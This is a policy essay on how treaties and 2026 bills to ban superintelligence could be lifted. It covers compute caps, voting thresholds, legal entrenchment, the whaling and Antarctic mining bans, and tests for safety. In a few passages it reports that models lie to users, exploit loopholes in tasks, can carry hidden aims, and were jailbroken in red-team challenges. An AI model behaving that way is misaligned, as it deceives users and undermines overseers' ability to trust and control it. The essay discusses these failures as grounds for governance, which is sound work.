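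The draft's research limits are meant to keep a given amount of computation from producing more capable AI over time. Article VIII restricts work that would greatly reduce the computation needed to train general-purpose AI, methods for spreading training across many unmonitored sites, and the development of better AI chips. The technical body would classify such work as controlled, meaning that governments must monitor it, or prohibited. If the limits worked perfectly, 10^24 FLOP would produce the same capability in twenty years as on the first day, and nobody would need to vote on the cap.

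Scher and colleagues expect some progress to be impossible to stop, so their draft has the technical body test models trained under the cap to see whether the limits need revising. Small gains would add up over the decades the halt might last. If efficiency rose by only 20% a year, the same computation would go 2.5 times as far after five years and 38 times as far after twenty. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. The director-general could respond to another such discovery by lowering the cap at once, but either government could restore the old cap thirty days later by withholding its approval.

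One clause does make tightening easier than loosening. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, who must be on site. Either government could in effect lower the cap to 10^22 FLOP throughout the coalition by refusing every request, unless the technical body had granted an exemption. Neither could lower the cap further on its own, so this power would become much less useful after about four years of threefold gains. Under the book's treaty, by contrast, a developer may go ahead if the agency does not respond within 30 days, although the agency can extend the deadline.

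A treaty could go further and keep every emergency cut to the cap in force until the whole council agreed to cancel it. The World Trade Organization uses a similar rule for rulings in trade disputes, which stand unless all members, including the winning side, agree to reject them. But a very cautious director with the support of one government could then reduce the cap to almost nothing, and governments that foresaw this might refuse to join.

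### Fifteen voters

A simple example shows what a higher threshold gains and what it costs. Suppose fifteen members vote on lifting a ban, and each judges the evidence independently. If the technology is still dangerous, each member has a 30% chance of wrongly favouring lifting. If it is safe, each has an 80% chance of rightly favouring it. The chance that the ban is lifted is the chance that at least the required number vote yes:

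P(at least k yes votes) = sum from i = k to 15 of C(15, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(15 − i)

Here p is each member's chance of voting yes, and C(15, i) is the number of ways to choose i members out of fifteen.

| Yes votes needed | Chance of lifting if the technology is dangerous | Chance of lifting if it is safe |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (simple majority) | 5.0% | 99.6% |
| 10 (two thirds) | 0.4% | 93.9% |
| 12 (four fifths) | 0.009% | 64.8% |
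| 15 (unanimity) | about 1 in 70 million | 3.5% |

Raising the requirement from eight votes to ten cuts the risk of mistakenly lifting a ban by more than 90% and rarely blocks a safe technology. Requiring twelve votes, the minimum under a three-quarters rule like the one for commercial whaling, makes a mistaken lifting very unlikely but blocks a safe technology about a third of the time.

Requiring all fifteen votes instead of twelve is much harder to justify. With one vote a year, a safe technology would be needlessly delayed by an average of about half a year under the twelve-vote rule and 27 years under unanimity. If the technology stayed dangerous for 20 years, unanimity would cut the chance of mistakenly lifting the ban in that time from about 0.2% to almost zero. If the technology is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, unanimity is worthwhile only if the disaster would be at least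 about 15,000 times as bad as one year of delay. People who give great weight to future generations may accept that ratio for human extinction, but at the ratio of 100 used in earlier examples, unanimity does far more harm than good.

If the United States and China had the same chances of error as the fifteen members, a council of the two would agree to lift the ban 9% of the time when it should stay and 64% of the time when it should be lifted. A simple majority of fifteen does better in both cases. The French mathematician Condorcet explained in 1785 that when independent voters are each more likely to be right than wrong, a majority of a large group is more reliable than a majority of a small one, because individual errors tend to cancel out.

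By this measure, the November agreement protects less well against honest mistakes than the book's treaty, even though it gives both governments a veto. But Scher and colleagues point out that powerful states will join only if the agreement serves their security interests, and neither the United States nor China is likely to let eight other countries decide when its rival may resume building superintelligence.

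Condorcet's result also reverses if members are more likely to be wrong than right. Suppose commercial pressure raises each member's chance of wrongly favouring lifting from 30% to 55%. A simple majority would then lift the ban 65% of the time, compared with 26% under a ten-vote rule and 4% under a twelve-vote rule. A supermajority therefore helps more when the council as a whole leans towards lifting too early than when its members make only scattered mistakes.

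### When votes are not independent

Governments read the same scientific reports and often follow their allies, so their votes are correlated. Suppose that half the time all fifteen members share one judgement, which is as likely to be wrong as any one member's. The rest of the time they judge independently, with the original chances of 30% and 80%. A simple majority would then wrongly lift the ban 17.5% of the time. Requiring twelve votes would reduce this only to 15%, and unanimity would do no better, because a shared mistake produces fifteen yes votes.

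Correlation between votes also makes unanimity easier to reach. In the same example, the chance that all fifteen members agree to lift the ban once the technology is safe rises from 3.5% to 42%. A strict voting rule therefore has smaller benefits and smaller drawbacks than it would if the votes were independent.

If all the members rely on the same flawed safety test, they may all make the same mistake, and requiring more votes would not correct it. Having several teams use different methods and data to examine whether the technology is safe would help more than raising the threshold from twelve votes to fifteen. The November agreement supports separate American and Chinese efforts to verify compliance, but it has no comparable arrangement for deciding whether superintelligence has become safe. It only lists possible conditions for lifting the restrictions.

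Members' shared interests can affect a vote as much as the evidence they share. If lifting a ban takes twelve of fifteen votes, any four members can keep it in place. Four allies who profit from the ban could block every attempt to lift it, even if the other eleven were certain that the technology was safe. Whether twelve is a sensible threshold therefore depends on how members' interests align, which can change during a long ban.

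### A limit with no end date

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, takes the strictest position on how long limits should last. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Aguirre argues that humanity should choose not to build AI that surpasses people across the board, and should enforce that choice with hard limits of 10^27 FLOP for training a model and 10^20 FLOP per second for running one. These limits would be indefinite, unlike those of a pause. The training limit is a thousand times higher than MIRI's, so it would allow larger models.

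An indefinite ban gives developers less reason to wait for it to end. If a treaty schedules a vote on lifting the ban in five years, a company has a reason to keep its research team together and lobby until then. If no vote is scheduled, the company has more reason to turn to products that the ban allows. An indefinite ban also means governments don't have to decide in advance what evidence would persuade them to lift it, which is hard to do for a technology that does not exist yet.

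The eroding cap is a problem for this approach too. Some authority would have to keep lowering the cap to keep it meaningful, and could also raise it unless the treaty allowed only reductions. Even a cap meant to be permanent therefore needs a voting rule.

How long a limit lasts also depends on who can repeal it. To make an indefinite limit last, the people who set it would have to restrict what later decision-makers can do.

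### Whether one majority may bind the next

Entrenching a rule means requiring more than the ordinary procedure to change it. Constitutions commonly do this, but lawyers disagree about whether a legislature may do it for an ordinary law, for example by passing a ban with 51% of the votes and requiring 75% to repeal it.

The traditional objection to entrenched laws is that every elected legislature has the same authority, so today's legislators have no right to restrict those elected ten years from now. Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule reject this view in *Legislative Entrenchment: A Reappraisal* (2002). They argue that legislatures routinely bind their successors, for example by borrowing money that later taxpayers must repay or approving judges who will serve for life. They see no good reason to accept these commitments while forbidding entrenched laws.

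Other legal scholars, including John Roberts and Erwin Chemerinsky in a 2003 reply, defend the traditional rule. A legislature that inherits an entrenched law lacks the votes to change it, even if most of its members were elected to do so, whereas one that inherits a large debt can still raise taxes or cut spending by an ordinary vote.

Entrenching a ban can be opposed because it binds later legislatures, but for superintelligence, concern for those legislatures can also support entrenchment, because lifting the ban too early may leave them with a disaster that no vote can reverse. Voters who care about the freedom of future majorities could therefore favour a demanding rule for lifting the ban, if those majorities have a realistic chance of meeting it.

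A separate objection to supermajority rules is that they give a minority a veto. John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport address this in *Symmetric Entrenchment* (2003). They would allow a law to be entrenched only if it passed by the same supermajority that its repeal requires. A narrow majority could not then lock in its own preferences, and an entrenched law would have broad support from the beginning. Later legislatures would also face the same threshold as the legislature that adopted the law.

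An AI ban that is easier to impose than to lift fails this test. Its supporters can reply that the two possible mistakes are not equally harmful, and that a demanding rule for starting a ban might delay it until after someone has built the technology. McGinnis and Rappaport's concern still applies to a ban that begins with narrow support. If 51% impose a ban and 74% later want to end it, a three-quarters rule lets the remaining 26% keep it in place, and the majority may stop regarding the ban as legitimate.

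Treaties partly avoid this problem because each state consents before the treaty binds it. If every party had to agree to the ban, then requiring every party to agree to end it is symmetric. The November agreement is symmetric in this way for the United States and China, but its other members must consent to join and then have no vote on later decisions. Under the book's treaty, every party accepts a cap of 10^24 FLOP when it joins, but eight council members can later raise it. Raising the cap is therefore easier than adopting it, the reverse of what supporters of an asymmetric rule want.

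### The bills of 2026

The national bills to ban superintelligence contain no supermajority rule for lifting the ban. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September 2026. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* reports that the campaign group ControlAI drew up the bill and that private members' bills very rarely become law. The government will not support the bill but may take narrower measures against national security risks, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026).

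ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, an earlier draft of the text, would make it a crime to develop, deploy or operate superintelligence. The ban has no expiry date, no scheduled review and no conditions for lifting it. Some supporting measures have time limits. For instance, an emergency order to stop a dangerous AI project lasts at most six months, and a minister who wants to renew it must review it and give Parliament reasons. Ministers must also reassess every six months whether the precautions they require of AI developers are adequate and no more restrictive than necessary.

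Some smaller rules in the draft also make restrictions easier to add than to remove. A minister can place a supplier of computing power under monitoring by giving it notice, but needs Parliament's approval to remove it from the register. Ministers can add to the list of dangerous AI skills that developers must avoid improving if Parliament approves. The draft itself requires the list to include four skills, among them carrying out cyberattacks and manipulating people, so dropping one of those would take a new law.

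None of this prevents a later Parliament from repealing the whole Act by a simple majority. Even a clause requiring a larger majority might not prevent this, as Britain's law on election dates showed. From 2011, an early general election normally needed the support of two thirds of all MPs. In 2019, after failing to get two thirds, the government got Parliament to set an election date through a short new law, which needed only a simple majority.

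In the United States, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes a permanent ban accompanied by a pause on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. The pause could end only after the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems.

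The condition for ending the pause is therefore administrative, and does not require anyone to show that advanced AI has become safe. A president could prolong the pause by leaving posts in the department empty, or end it sooner by filling them quickly and having the department issue weak rules. Neither would require Congress to amend the law.

The definition of superintelligence could also be used to loosen the ban. The summary by Sanders and Casar covers systems that match or exceed human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". This is much wider than a definition limited to AI that greatly outperforms people at essentially all cognitive tasks, and some would say that existing systems already meet it. A wider ban would give more companies and users a reason to seek its repeal or a narrower reading of its terms. Even some supporters may not want the ban to be permanent. Swante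 Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who endorsed the bill in a personal capacity, told the Associated Press that a ban would be positive "for the foreseeable future".

Repealing the Act through the ordinary procedure could still take more than a bare majority in Congress, because opponents in the Senate can usually force supporters to find 60 of 100 votes, and the president can veto a repeal. Passing the Act involves the same obstacles, so they do not make the ban harder to lift than to impose.

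Both bills also call for international action. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, an announcement by Sanders's office, says the bill would have the United States seek agreements to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world, but gives no rule for ending them. ControlAI's draft lists what a treaty should contain, including inspections and ways to induce other countries to join, but does not mention amendment, withdrawal or termination. If negotiators also left these out of the treaty, the default rule of unanimity would apply, and repealing the British Act would not release Britain from the treaty.

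## Two bans that only a supermajority can lift: whaling and Antarctic mining

The international bans on commercial whaling and Antarctic mining have no expiry date, and a simple majority of members cannot lift either. When governments adopted the whaling ban in 1982, they promised to review it against the scientific evidence, and the whaling countries have been trying to end it ever since. The treaty that bans Antarctic mining has a more detailed procedure for lifting the ban, part of which cannot be used until 2048.

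### How the whaling ban passed

The *1946 International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* (Centre for International Law, 1946) created the International Whaling Commission, in which each member government has one vote. A Schedule attached to the Convention sets catch limits, seasons and protected areas. Changing the Schedule takes three quarters of the votes cast, not counting abstentions, whether the change makes limits stricter or looser. McGinnis and Rappaport want this symmetry for entrenched laws. Under Article V, changes must also "be based on scientific findings" and take the interests of the whaling industry into account.

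During the 1970s, opponents of whaling could not reach a three-quarters majority, because eight to ten of the roughly twenty members supported whaling. Another 18 countries joined between 1980 and 1982, most of them opposed to whaling. According to a congressional staff report printed in *Review of the 34th International Whaling Commission Meeting* (House Committee on Foreign Affairs, 1982), the Commission voted in July 1982 to set all commercial catch limits at zero. The vote was 25 to 7, with five abstentions, and 24 votes would have been enough.

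Supporters had won some of those votes with concessions. The ban would start only after three years, and whalers would get generous quotas in the meantime. The Netherlands had proposed a ten-year limit, which would have required supporters to win a new three-quarters majority in the 1990s to keep the ban, but it withdrew the proposal. Whaling countries therefore needed a three-quarters majority to lift the ban. According to the staff report, the sponsors chose zero catch limits over a declared moratorium so that whaling countries would have to win that majority separately for each stock, meaning the whales of one species in one area.

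The whaling ban is paragraph 10(e) of the *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling, 1946 Schedule* (International Whaling Commission, 2018). It sets catch limits at zero from the 1985/86 season on the open sea and the 1986 season on the coasts. It commits the Commission to assess the ban's effects on whale stocks by 1990 and to "consider modification of this provision". It does not specify any finding that would end the ban.

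Japan's commissioner complained in 1982 that no scientist had recommended a total ban that year. According to the staff report, however, whaling countries had supplied so little reliable data that nobody could calculate safe limits. But the ban also covered the minke whales of the Southern Hemisphere, even though the Seychelles, which proposed the ban, had accepted earlier in the same meeting that these whales were in no danger of extinction.

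### The science and the vote

The Commission's Scientific Committee then spent more than eight years on the Revised Management Procedure, a method for calculating safe catches from uncertain population figures. It would forbid hunting any population below 54% of its pre-whaling size, and its quotas would let populations grow to more than 70% of that size. In 1992 the Commission accepted a draft. The Los Angeles Times' *World Ban on Whaling to Continue* (1992) reported that members might lift the ban the following year.

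At the 1993 meeting in Kyoto, the Commission declined to adopt the finished procedure, although the committee of about a hundred scientists had backed it unanimously. The committee's chair, the British whale expert Philip Hammond, resigned. According to The Independent's *Head of whaling body quits over 'political move'*, Hammond asked in his letter what the point of a scientific committee was if the Commission treated its unanimous advice "with contempt". He stressed that adopting the procedure would not have committed anyone to ending the ban, so his complaint was that the Commission would not even approve the method of measurement. A letter to the same newspaper, *Politics and science in the whaling debate*, replied that Hammond could hardly expect a minority of whaling nations to dominate the Commission, and that nobody outside the committee had yet confirmed its simulations.

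A year later the Commission did accept the procedure. Its *Resolution on the Revised Management Scheme* (1994) describes the main scientific work as complete, but it forbids using the procedure until members have also agreed on inspectors, observers and a way to keep total catches within the limits. It also confirms that the ban still applies. The Commission had good reason to make these further demands, because it had just learned that the Soviet Union had left large numbers of whales, including blue and humpback whales, out of its catch reports.

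Negotiations on the inspection scheme lasted more than a decade. A background note to the Commission's *Statement issued at the conclusion of the special Commissioners' meeting* (2002) lists what governments still had to settle, including how many observers to send, how to track ships, whether to keep a DNA register of every whale killed, and who would pay. By 2007 the talks had reached an impasse, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–14 September 2018* (2018). In 2006, members had voted 33 to 32 for a declaration that the ban was no longer necessary. The declaration had no legal effect on the ban because changing the Schedule requires a three-quarters majority.

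### Objections, a reservation and a departure

Under Article V of the Convention, a government that objects in time to a change is exempt from it. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union all objected to the ban. Peru withdrew its objection in 1983, and Japan did so in stages in 1987 and 1988. Norway never did, so it can lawfully set its own quotas. In 1993 it allowed its whalers to catch 296 minke whales, 160 of them for commercial sale.

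Iceland missed its chance to object in 1982 and could no longer get an exemption as a member. It left the Convention in 1992 and rejoined in October 2002 with a reservation exempting it from paragraph 10(e). It promised not to allow commercial whaling before 2006, or after that while talks on inspection were making progress. Eighteen governments protested against the reservation, and Mexico declared that it would not regard Iceland as a party, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. Iceland resumed whaling in 2006.

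Japan had given up its exemption, so it hunted under Article VIII of the Convention, which lets governments issue permits for scientific research. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that the research aims of Japan's Antarctic programme did not justify the number of whales killed. At the 2018 meeting in Brazil, Japan proposed a new committee that would suggest catch limits for stocks the scientists considered healthy. It also wanted future changes to the Schedule to need only a simple majority. India suggested two thirds as a compromise. Japan's plan lost by 27 votes to 41, short of even a simple majority.

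The Commission held three votes in 2018 that, like the 1982 vote, required three quarters:

| Proposal | For and against | Share in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero commercial catch limits (1982) | 25–7 | 78% | Adopted |
| New rules for aboriginal hunts (2018) | 58–7 | 89% | Adopted |
| South Atlantic whale sanctuary (2018) | 39–25 | 61% | Rejected |
| Japan's plan (2018) | 27–41 | 40% | Rejected |

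Under Article XI, a member can leave on 30 June of any year if it gives notice by 1 January. The Commission's executive secretary confirmed Japan's departure on 1 July 2019 in a circular, *Withdrawal of the Government of Japan from the International Convention* (Lent, 2019). Japan resumed commercial whaling in its own waters and stopped hunting in the Antarctic.

The whaling ban has survived further challenges. In *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling*, Kessler (2026) reports that Antigua and Barbuda and several co-sponsors proposed a draft resolution that might have reopened the way to commercial whaling. It was dropped on the last day of the Commission's latest meeting, in Hobart, Australia. At the same meeting, a proposed South Atlantic sanctuary fell four votes short of the required three-quarters majority. Norway, Iceland and Japan still hunt whales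 commercially, though Iceland's government plans a bill for spring 2027 that could permanently end whaling in its waters, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *«Bittere Bilanz» in Hobart*.

Antigua and Barbuda voted for the ban in 1982 and has never hunted whales commercially. According to *NGOs appellieren an Tropenparadies Antigua und Barbuda*, a press release from the campaign group OceanCare, the country's commissioner was asked in 2024 about a possible deal with Japan. The commissioner pointed to more than $200 million in Japanese support over two decades and asked whether that was wrong. The ban's supporters also relied on new members to reach the required three-quarters majority in 1982. A voting threshold offers less protection when either side can recruit voters who have little at stake.

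### Can members ignore a condition that has been met?

Critics accuse the Commission of unfairly changing the conditions for lifting the ban. The members adopted the ban when the science was poor and promised to reconsider it when the science improved. Scientists then produced a method that the Commission accepted, but the members added a demand for inspections that they never agreed on. Some governments have since made clear that no evidence about whale numbers would change their vote. In its policy paper *The International Whaling Commission*, the UK government opposes all whaling except limited subsistence hunting by aboriginal communities.

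Defenders reply that the Commission promised only to consider changing the limits, and that governments may change their values. Many people now object to killing whales at all, however many there are. At the 2018 meeting, New Zealand rejected the charge that the Commission had failed to set catch limits, arguing that it had set them at zero.

The wording of paragraph 10(e) supports the defenders. The Convention as a whole supports them less, because its stated purpose is to conserve whales so that the whaling industry can develop in an orderly way. Governments that no longer share this purpose could have tried to rewrite the Convention, but they have used its catch limits to pursue a different purpose. The critics' case is also incomplete, because only the scientific part of the test was ever met, and it was reasonable to require an inspection scheme after the Soviet deception. The United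 States pointed out in 2018 that Japan's plan did not address whether supervision was adequate.

The same dispute could arise under the Statement on Superintelligence, which never obliges members to lift the ban. A government could accept that superintelligence had become safe and popular but still vote against lifting the ban because it feared unemployment or a rival's lead. Governments that expect this will have little trust in a promise to lift the ban eventually. Norway kept its exemption and has hunted whales lawfully ever since, while Japan gave up its exemption before the promised review and spent the next three decades trying to change the rule. A country joining an AI ban might therefore insist on an exemption from the start.

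A treaty can instead give a scientific finding legal effect, as the rules for aboriginal hunts that the Commission adopted in 2018 do. From 2026, existing quotas continue for another six years if the Scientific Committee advises that they will not harm the stock, the hunting country asks for no change, and the Commission finds that the country has reported on time and is continuing the same hunt. Opponents then no longer get a chance to block the hunt every few years. An AI treaty could likewise raise the compute cap automatically after a favourable report, perhaps unless three quarters of the members objected. But if the report was wrong, a minority that had noticed the error could not stop the increase. Drafters who worry more about lifting a ban by mistake than about keeping it too long will therefore prefer to leave the final decision to a vote, even though members may then keep the ban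 after the condition for lifting it has been met.

### The ban on Antarctic mining

In 1988, governments agreed on a convention that would have regulated mining in Antarctica. Australia and France refused to bring it into force and pushed for a ban instead. In October 1991, governments signed the resulting Madrid Protocol (formally the *Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty*), which came into force in January 1998. Article 7 prohibits any activity relating to mineral resources except scientific research.

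Article 25 of the Protocol sets the rules for changing the Antarctic mining ban. Most of the power lies with the Consultative Parties, the states with decision-making rights under the Antarctic Treaty. There were 26 of them when governments adopted the Protocol and 29 by 2016.

| Step | At any time | At a review conference, from January 2048 |
|---|---|---|
| Adopting a change | All Consultative Parties | A majority of all parties, including three quarters of the 26 original Consultative Parties |
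| Bringing it into force | Ratification by all Consultative Parties | Ratification by three quarters of the Consultative Parties, including all 26 original ones |
| Rules to replace the ban | A binding mining regime must be in force | The amendment must include such a regime |
| Leaving if the change stalls | No such right | Any party may give notice if the change is not in force after three years |

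The review conference takes place only if a Consultative Party asks for one after the Protocol has been in force for 50 years. Adopting an amendment would need the votes of three quarters of the 26 original Consultative Parties, which means at least 20, so seven of them could block it.

Bringing the amendment into force would be harder, because all 26 original states would have to ratify it. In practice, each would have a veto in 2048, as it does today. Three quarters of the Consultative Parties would also have to ratify, but the 26 make up about 90% of the current 29, so this requirement would matter only if there were at least 35 Consultative Parties.

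The ban can be lifted only if a mining regime replaces it. That regime must include an agreed way to decide whether mining is acceptable and on what conditions, and it must protect the positions of both the countries that claim territory in Antarctica and those that reject such claims. Members therefore can't delete Article 7 and write the mining rules later.

The right to leave limits the power of the veto. Suppose 25 of the original 26 states want to replace the ban with strict mining rules, and one refuses to ratify the amendment. Three years after the amendment's adoption, any party may give notice of withdrawal from the Protocol, which takes effect two years later. The refusing state would keep the ban in force, but the Protocol might lose the members most likely to mine, so that state would have a strong reason to negotiate. Even if a conference adopted an amendment in 2048, no withdrawal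 by this route could take effect before 2053.

### The belief that the ban expires in 2048

The Antarctic mining ban does not expire in 2048, although many articles treat that year as an end date. The World Economic Forum (2018) suggested that the Consultative Parties could reject the ban in 2048 and start extracting minerals, but left out the votes, the ratifications and the mining regime that would have to come first. The Antarctic Treaty countries unanimously reaffirmed the ban in 2016, partly in response to inaccurate reports of its expiry (MercoPress, 2016). Even the review is not automatic, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *Twenty five years of the Protocol on Antarctic environmental protection*.

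Daily Maverick (2024) points out that the ban can still be lifted after 2048, an option the United States wanted in the 1991 negotiations, and that a single state can call for the review. It is therefore also a mistake to treat the ban as permanent. But a single state cannot give itself the special right to leave, which arises only after at least 20 of the original Consultative Parties, and a majority of all parties, have voted for an amendment that includes a mining regime. If a conference ends without adopting such an amendment, the ban continues.

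### How far the two bans resemble a ban on AI

The main advantage of the Antarctic rules is that governments knew them when they signed. The whaling countries learned only later that they would have to negotiate an inspection scheme before the ban could end. An AI treaty could follow the Antarctic sequence by requiring a working system of licences and inspections before anyone raises the compute cap. This would prevent a gap between the old limits and their replacement. It would also give governments that want to keep the ban a second way to block its end, by refusing to agree on the new system. The Antarctic right to leave would not solve this, because it depends on members first adopting a replacement. It would also be dangerous in a ban on superintelligence, because one departing state might be enough to cause the disaster the ban is meant to prevent.

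Neither ban has faced as much commercial pressure as an AI ban would. Mexico observed at the 2018 whaling meeting that people eat little whale meat and that consumption is falling. Even so, governments have worked for decades to win votes on behalf of the small whaling industry. Nobody was mining in Antarctica when the Protocol was signed, so no company had to close a mine. By contrast, the companies that would profit from lifting a ban on superintelligence include some of the most valuable in the world. The survival of the two bans is therefore weak evidence that a three-quarters rule would protect an AI ban.

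A whaling ban can also succeed despite exemptions. EIA (2024), a campaign group, counts more than 44,000 whales that Japan, Norway and Iceland have killed since 1986. Yet the number killed worldwide fell from 6,718 in 1986 to 1,213 in 2023, according to Statista, a drop of 82% even though the later figure includes aboriginal hunts. Whale populations can recover while a few countries keep hunting, but a ban on superintelligence could fail completely if one exempt country built it. An AI treaty therefore could not safely copy the right to object, and would lack a compromise that helped hold the Whaling Commission together. In 1982 the Netherlands feared that a ban would drive the whaling countries out, and the right to object gave those countries a way to stay.

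A catch limit of zero or a prohibition on mining stays just as strict even if the members never agree on anything again, but a compute cap may need repeated cuts to stay equally strict. Requiring three quarters of the votes has kept the whaling ban in place, but it has also blocked the South Atlantic sanctuary, which 61% of those voting supported in 2018. If an AI treaty required the same majority to lower the compute cap, a minority could let the ban erode by voting against every reduction.

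## Scientific consensus as a condition for lifting

The Statement on Superintelligence would keep its ban until there is "broad scientific consensus" that superintelligence "will be done safely and controllably". It does not specify which scientists must agree, how many, or who would certify the consensus. It also does not specify exactly what they must agree on, whereas the whaling scientists knew what question they had to answer.

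### What the condition leaves open

The choice of experts could decide the outcome before anyone looks at the evidence. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5% and the average was 16.2%. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the audience at a Harvard event gave an average of 50.5% to nearly the same question before the event began. The small change in wording and the more than two years between the surveys may explain some of the difference, but the audience had also chosen to attend an event on the subject. People who make a career of studying AI's dangers may likewise give higher estimates than people who build AI.

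Answers also depend on wording. When AI Impacts repeated its survey in December 2024, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but put the same chance of machines being able to take over every occupation at 2098. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), published by the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports that those who ran the survey do not know why the two answers are 56 years apart. If a treaty used such a survey to decide whether to lift a ban, the official who drafted the question might affect the verdict more than several years of research.

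The Statement's wording is harder to satisfy than it looks, because "will be done safely" is a prediction about how developers will behave. A scientist could believe that a careful team could build superintelligence safely, but that the company most likely to build it would cut corners. That scientist would have to vote against lifting the ban, more because of companies and governments than because of computer science.

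Even the signatories describe the standard differently. In Hardin's launch announcement, Yoshua Bengio asks for AI systems "fundamentally incapable of harming people", whether through their own misbehaviour or malicious use. Few useful technologies would meet that standard. "Safely and controllably" could mean something much weaker, such as a risk comparable to that of other industries.

"Broad consensus" might mean that 70% of experts agree, or 95%, or that no serious objection is left unanswered. A survey can measure a percentage, but it gives someone who has thought about the question for ten minutes the same weight as someone who has worked on it for ten years. A written assessment can weigh arguments, as the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change do. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, single out a scientific panel under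 the United Nations and the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, as candidates for this work. They also cite advice to involve policymakers and to publish several reports with different contributors.

So far such reports have only informed governments. If one sentence in a report could end a ban, governments and companies would fight over that sentence, and its scientists would find it harder to write what they thought. A treaty could instead have scientists publish an assessment and members vote on whether it meets the condition, but the members could then ignore the scientists, as happened with the whaling moratorium.

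### MIRI's four conditions

Scher and colleagues offer four possible conditions for lifting the restrictions in their draft agreement: a strong alignment research field with years of success solving its problems, an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work, strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous AI, and a globally monitored development project that proceeds with due caution.

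A record of success is hard to fake quickly because it takes time to build, but researchers who choose their own problems can build one on easy problems. Scher and colleagues mention some failures that could serve as an entry test. Users can still trick leading models into producing forbidden output, and models sometimes lie to users or exploit loopholes in their tasks. A field that could not fix these failures would not be ready for superintelligence. Fixing them would be less conclusive, because researchers would build their record on weaker systems during the ban, and Scher and colleagues expect the hardest problems to appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure.

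The condition about alignment methods mostly restates the Statement's requirement and has the same gaps. Controls on misuse are easier to check. Finke suggests judging them by how well they prevent incidents with existing AI, and cites a database that recorded 370 AI incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors. But someone who wanted to prolong the ban could stage incidents, and a year with few incidents involving today's systems would be weak evidence about much more capable ones.

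A global project to build superintelligence is an odd condition for lifting the ban, because creating the project would be the first step in lifting it. The project would still have to decide when it was safe to go further. Finke adds that if the treaty required a particular country to take part, that country could keep the ban in force by staying out.

Scher and colleagues also say that leaders may want solutions to unemployment, the concentration of power and international instability before they lift the restrictions. These are real dangers, but no society has ever solved unemployment. A government that wants to keep the ban can cite each unmet condition as another reason to delay lifting it, even if every expert accepts that the technology is under control.

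### An expert council

Finke proposes that members appoint a council of experts to estimate the chance of a catastrophe such as human extinction over the next 25 years, once with the agreement in place and once without it. The members would end the agreement when the two estimates no longer differed substantially. (Finke's text states the comparison the other way round, apparently by a slip.) Comparing these risks is better than asking whether superintelligence is safe, because the comparison takes account of the ban's own failures. If secret projects had become so common that the risk was 6% with the ban and 7% without it, the council would report that the ban was achieving little, although the technology was still dangerous.

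A council also needs a rule for combining its members' estimates. Suppose the treaty allows the ban to be lifted when the estimated risk is below 1%, and nineteen of twenty members put the risk at 0.1% while one puts it at 20%. The ban can end if the council uses the median, which is 0.1%, but not if it uses the average, which is about 1.1%. Averaging allows one member to keep the ban in place by giving a high estimate. The median would stay at 0.1% even if nine members were convinced that everyone would die. Neither rule is obviously right, since the lone dissenter might be unreasonable or might be the only member who has noticed a flaw.

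Governments would also know how much the appointments mattered. Many AI researchers have published their estimates of the risk, so a government could predict candidates' verdicts from past interviews and nominate those likely to give the verdict it wants. Fixed terms and a nominating role for scientific academies would make this harder, but a government could still reject a verdict it disliked.

### A list of problems to solve

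A treaty could list technical problems whose solution would allow the ban to end, instead of asking for an overall judgement. Finke compares this to the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions in mathematics for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. To certify a solution, the institute requires that it be published, then waits two years to see whether mathematicians generally accept it. A list fixed in advance would also protect governments from what the whaling countries complained about, requirements that grew after they had signed.

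The list would be hard to write. Barnett and Scher believe that many safety problems are still unknown, and that the field lacks even a theoretical roadmap for solving the known ones with confidence. A list written in 2026 might therefore omit the problem that turns out to matter most. If members could add to the list later, the target would no longer be fixed.

Finke describes two tests drawn from current practice. In one, from work by Zou and colleagues, paid testers spend a fixed time trying to make an AI system produce harmful output. In a total of 3,000 hours, no tester succeeded on all ten test cases, although testers succeeded on many individual cases. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, within five days several people found methods that worked on all ten. A treaty that relied on the paid testers' results would therefore have certified an inadequate defence.

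The other test requires researchers to identify all the distinct concepts inside a model and explain its output completely in terms of them. Passing this test would be strong evidence, because inspectors could look for a hidden aim instead of waiting for the model to act on it. But, as Finke acknowledges, researchers have not agreed on a version precise enough to use in a treaty. In 2025 Scher and colleagues wrote that researchers could sometimes link features inside a model to particular inputs, but that its deeper workings remained effectively opaque.

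### Proofs of safety

The most demanding test would be a mathematical proof. Finke cites a 2023 proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro as an example. Researchers would first extract the algorithms a neural network has learned and rewrite them as ordinary code. They would then state the safety requirements in a formal language and attach to the code a proof that it satisfies them. Other layers of the system would run only code that has a valid proof.

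Proofs have an unusual political advantage because a simple program can check them. The United States and China could each write their own checker and would not need to trust each other's scientists. Finding the proofs may also become easier. AI systems are already answering mathematical questions that had been open for decades, as the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) notes.

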